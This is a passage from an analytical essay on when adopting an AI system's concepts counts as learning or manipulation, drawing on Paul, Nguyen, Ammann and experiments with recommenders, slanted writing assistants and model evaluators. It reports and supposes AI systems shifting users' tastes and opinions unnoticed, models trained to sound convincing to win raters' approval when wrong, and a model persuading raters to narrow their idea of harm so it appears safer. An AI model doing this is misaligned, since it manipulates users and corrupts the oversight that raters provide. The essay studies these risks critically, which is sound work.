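Some philosophers reply that people can know more in advance than Paul allows. Someone who has looked after a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent, just as someone who has eaten red and green grapes can guess what a yellow one is like. Paul's answer is that a person with similar enough experience has already been through the transformation. Transformation can also be gradual. In Paul's example of love, having coffee or dinner with someone doesn't transform anyone, but decades together can. A short trial of a new app may therefore not be enough, since one evening with a feed may reveal little about what a year of it would do.

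People can also learn from others who have already changed, but they need to check which people a figure covers. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do, so the overall figure is a poor guide for a woman who may decline one. Surveys of users can mislead in a similar way. Suppose 100 people try a feed, 40 give it up, and 54 of the remaining 60 are glad about how it changed them. The platform can report 90% approval, but if nobody who left is glad, the figure for everyone who tried it is 54%.

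Later endorsement still has some value. Every education changes the person who judges it, so if being changed disqualified people from judging, nobody could say that school had done them good. The fable suggests a better test, which is to bring the grapes within reach. If the fox now wants them, its dislike was only an adjustment to not having them. By contrast, someone who has learned that a food makes them ill will still refuse it when it is easy to get. A platform could offer its users a much wider choice for several weeks and see whether they keep their new tastes.

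People could also reconsider after finding out how they changed. A student in the restaurant experiment might believe they have sophisticated taste because an algorithm seemed to have detected it. They would lose that reason if they learned that every student saw the same advert.

Even an informed person judges a new taste by some further standard, such as wanting to be healthy or well informed, and a system might have changed that standard too. Asking whether the person endorses that standard appeals to yet another one, and Ashton and Franklin note that people can have preferences about preferences at any number of levels. The questions remain circular until they reach a standard the system hasn't affected, and a changed person may not be able to tell which one that is. Avoiding this circularity requires outside evidence, such as a record of the person's earlier views or the judgement of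 people who stayed away from the system.

### Good processes and borrowed values

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann focuses on how values change rather than whether the new values are better. She compares a man who goes to concerts because he suspects there is something in jazz he hasn't yet grasped with a woman whose cult uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. Both end up loving jazz, but only his change seems legitimate, because he directed it himself and could have stopped at any time. Ammann places a third person, who came to love jazz through a recommender system, somewhere between them. This person wasn't coerced but didn't set out to change, and the system may have made it harder to stop.

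Someone can control the process and still lose something. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes people whose values are rich, or still forming, and who encounter a simplified version of them, often a number. In value capture, the simplified version takes over their decisions, and they don't adapt it to their lives. Two people on holiday with one of Nguyen's relatives turned down the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps on their fitness trackers. They had bought the trackers willingly, and wanting to walk more isn't a mistake.

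Nguyen objects to taking over a standard unchanged, because people who do this miss the chance to find out what suits them, even if they consent to it. He doesn't object to numbers or outside influence as such. Someone who counts steps, and checks every few months whether this is making them feel better, is still in charge. Nguyen himself was miserable when he tried to advance up rock climbing's standard scale of difficulty, and happier once he looked for elegant climbs instead.

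In what Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values in the old words but apply them using the new measure. An academic may sincerely claim to care about truth while judging every article by its citations. Similarly, a rater could keep looking for "helpful" answers while judging helpfulness as the model would. A survey of the rater's values would show no change, which is one reason to compare verdicts on particular answers.

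### Five questions

These accounts, together with the earlier cases, suggest five questions to ask when people adopt a machine's concept.

- Is there an outside check? Without one, nobody can measure directly whether adopting the concept made people's judgements better.
- Can people use the concept without the machine? If they can apply it to new cases, they can also discover where it fails and adapt it.
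- Does the system gain from the change itself? Gaining from influence isn't enough to raise suspicion, since a program that sets maths exercises is useful only if it changes what pupils believe. The warning sign is a reward that would rise even if the change were bad for the person. A tutoring program rewarded for minutes of use has such a reward, while one rewarded for results in an independent exam mostly doesn't.
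- Could people see the influence and refuse it? They need to be able to do both, because noticing an influence doesn't always make it possible to resist.
- Do enough people stay unexposed to notice an error? Most accounts of manipulation concern one influencer and one target, so they leave this out. A colleague can correct one person's mistake, but not if the colleague has adopted it too.

The answers don't add up to a single score, because the outside check matters most for deciding whether people learned something, while the system's gain and people's ability to refuse matter most for deciding whether it manipulated them. Unexposed people help with both decisions, since they may notice an error even if nobody intended it.

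| Case | Outside check | Use without the machine | System gains from the change | People can see and refuse it | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go professionals | Game results, but few tests of progress over time | Yes, though partly from memory | No | They can see it, but refusing is costly | Almost no professionals |
| Chess concepts taught to grandmasters | Possible through games, but not used | Yes, on new puzzles soon afterwards | No | Yes | Nearly all players |
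| Predicted ratings | Only ratings given without the number | Not a concept, and lasting effects untested | Slightly, if it makes predictions look accurate | They see the number but may not notice its pull | Available if the platform hides some predictions |
| Preference-shifting recommenders | None that is independent of users' tastes | Unclear | Yes, over long horizons | Rarely | Non-users, and users of other feeds |
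| Slanted writing assistants | Little for moral and political questions | Opinions shift, but for how long is unclear | Whoever chose the slant may gain | Often not, even after a warning | Many people for now |
| Model evaluators | Only where someone knows the answers | Largely untested | Yes, if approval is the reward | They see the answers but may not notice their standards moving | Only if developers set them aside |

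### Where the answers conflict

In Go, the engine gains nothing from changing how professionals play, and they study with it openly. They can't easily refuse to use it, but the pressure comes from rivals who would use it anyway. This isn't manipulation on any of the three accounts, and professionals have probably learned something about openings. But they could all share an error without noticing. Outsiders exposed KataGo's mistake about rings by training a program to attack it, so even if every professional has studied with the engine, errors can still be found if somebody deliberately looks for them.

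The grandmasters have the best answers in the table, but good answers about the process can't replace the missing independent check, because the grandmasters were graded against AlphaZero's own moves. The best sign that they kept control is that one of them rejected a pawn move by AlphaZero that led to a draw. In Nguyen's terms, this player used AlphaZero's standard without letting it take over.

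An influence can be hidden even when its source is visible. Users see a predicted rating but may not realise that it has pulled their own rating toward it. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, a retailer that deliberately inflated predictions to sell stock would be manipulating its customers, while one that displayed honest predictions would not, even if both pulled ratings in the same way. Carroll and colleagues point out that the algorithm usually can't decide to inflate a rating, so the manipulator in such a case is the company.

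Recommenders with long horizons have the worst answers in the table, but the evidence that they change people's tastes is weak. The table shows that such a system has an incentive to change tastes and that few people would notice, but it doesn't show that any system has done so. A recommender that helps someone discover French cinema could also increase their use of the platform, and its influence could be just as hard to notice. Since a change that benefits the system may also benefit the user, offering the user a wider choice of films for several weeks would be a better test of manipulation than measuring how much their tastes changed.

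Writing assistants are a difficult case for two of the accounts. People who wrote with a slanted assistant were thinking and composing sentences, so it didn't simply bypass their reasoning. Hidden influence seems a better description, since most of Jakesch and colleagues' participants didn't notice the slant. But in Williams-Ceci and Naaman's experiments, people who had been warned about the bias shifted as much as others did. If a warning is enough to make an influence open, then the assistant manipulated only the unwarned group, although it affected both alike. Defenders of the account could reply that the warned participants still didn't know which of their thoughts came from the assistant. That is plausible, but it means an accurate disclosure can still fail to give people the awareness they need to refuse.

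With evaluators, manipulation and circular oversight can occur separately. The annotators who saw GPT-4's labels could reject them, and GPT-4 gained no reward when they agreed, so it was hardly manipulating them, although its labels ruined the answer key. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training rewarded models for convincing output, but the evaluators had not adopted the models' standard. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's authoritative tone may come from this kind of training, because it wins raters' approval even when the answer is wrong.

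### When no score settles who is right

Some concepts have no complete outside check. Two people can agree on every fact about a company's bonuses and still disagree about whether the bonuses are fair. Disputes about harm are partly factual, since doctors can count how many people a product injures, but counting can't settle whether humiliating someone is a harm of the same kind.

People have often been right to change such concepts. The term "sexual harassment" came into use only in the 1970s. Once people had a name for it, they could group incidents that employers had treated as flirting or as one worker's bad luck. People came to accept the new concept by comparing cases, listening to those affected and arguing, without an experiment to prove that it was better.

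We shouldn't reject a good argument of this kind just because it came from a machine. Suppose a model points out that a manager punished two employees differently for the same careless mistake because only one of them happened to cause an accident. Whether the manager can justify this doesn't depend on who noticed it. Keeping machines out of such discussions would also have a drawback, because a model that never questioned its users' idea of fairness could help preserve whatever is wrong with it. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

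This argument assumes that people can be wrong about which concept of fairness to use. In *Value Magnetism*, Richardson (2024) criticises the view that people's goals and interests determine which concepts they ought to use. On that view, a machine that changed people's goals could also change which concept was right for them, so it would be hard to say that it had misled them. Richardson argues instead that factors partly independent of people's values settle some disputes about concepts. If so, a machine could teach people something about fairness or mislead them about it, but we would still need a way to tell which it had done.

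The first reason for special limits is that models can easily argue either side. If Jakesch and colleagues' assistant changed someone's opinion of social media, that change is no evidence about social media, because the assistant would have moved them the other way if it had been given different instructions. Its argument might still be good, but to find out, the person has to examine the premises and look for objections, which is difficult while the assistant is finishing their sentences.

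Errors about such concepts are also harder to correct. A player who wrongly judges a group doomed and leaves it undefended may lose the game, but someone with a poor concept of harm may never see a result that reveals the mistake. If many people take the concept from the same model, fewer people will be left who would object. Their approval can also benefit the model directly. Suppose raters learn from a model to count only physical injury as harm. They will stop marking down answers that humiliate people, and the model will appear safer without having changed.

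These reasons support limiting how a machine influences such concepts more than limiting which conclusions it may argue for. Developers could avoid rewarding a model for changing its users' moral views, and have it present the best objections alongside its own argument. When someone proposes a new definition of harm for raters to use, people who haven't worked with the model could judge the reasons for it.

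Researchers could also test whether an argument persuades people by itself. One group would discuss a disputed case privately with a model, while another read the same argument as plain text with no author named. If only the first group changed its mind, the conversation must have added something, which could be pressure, flattery or useful answers to people's questions. Asking both groups to respond to new objections without help would show whether those who changed their minds understood why. Good answers wouldn't prove them right, since people can understand and defend a bad argument.

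The strictest limits should apply to the concepts people use to judge the machine itself. If a model persuaded its raters that their idea of harm was too broad, their oversight would become circular, even if the model were correct.
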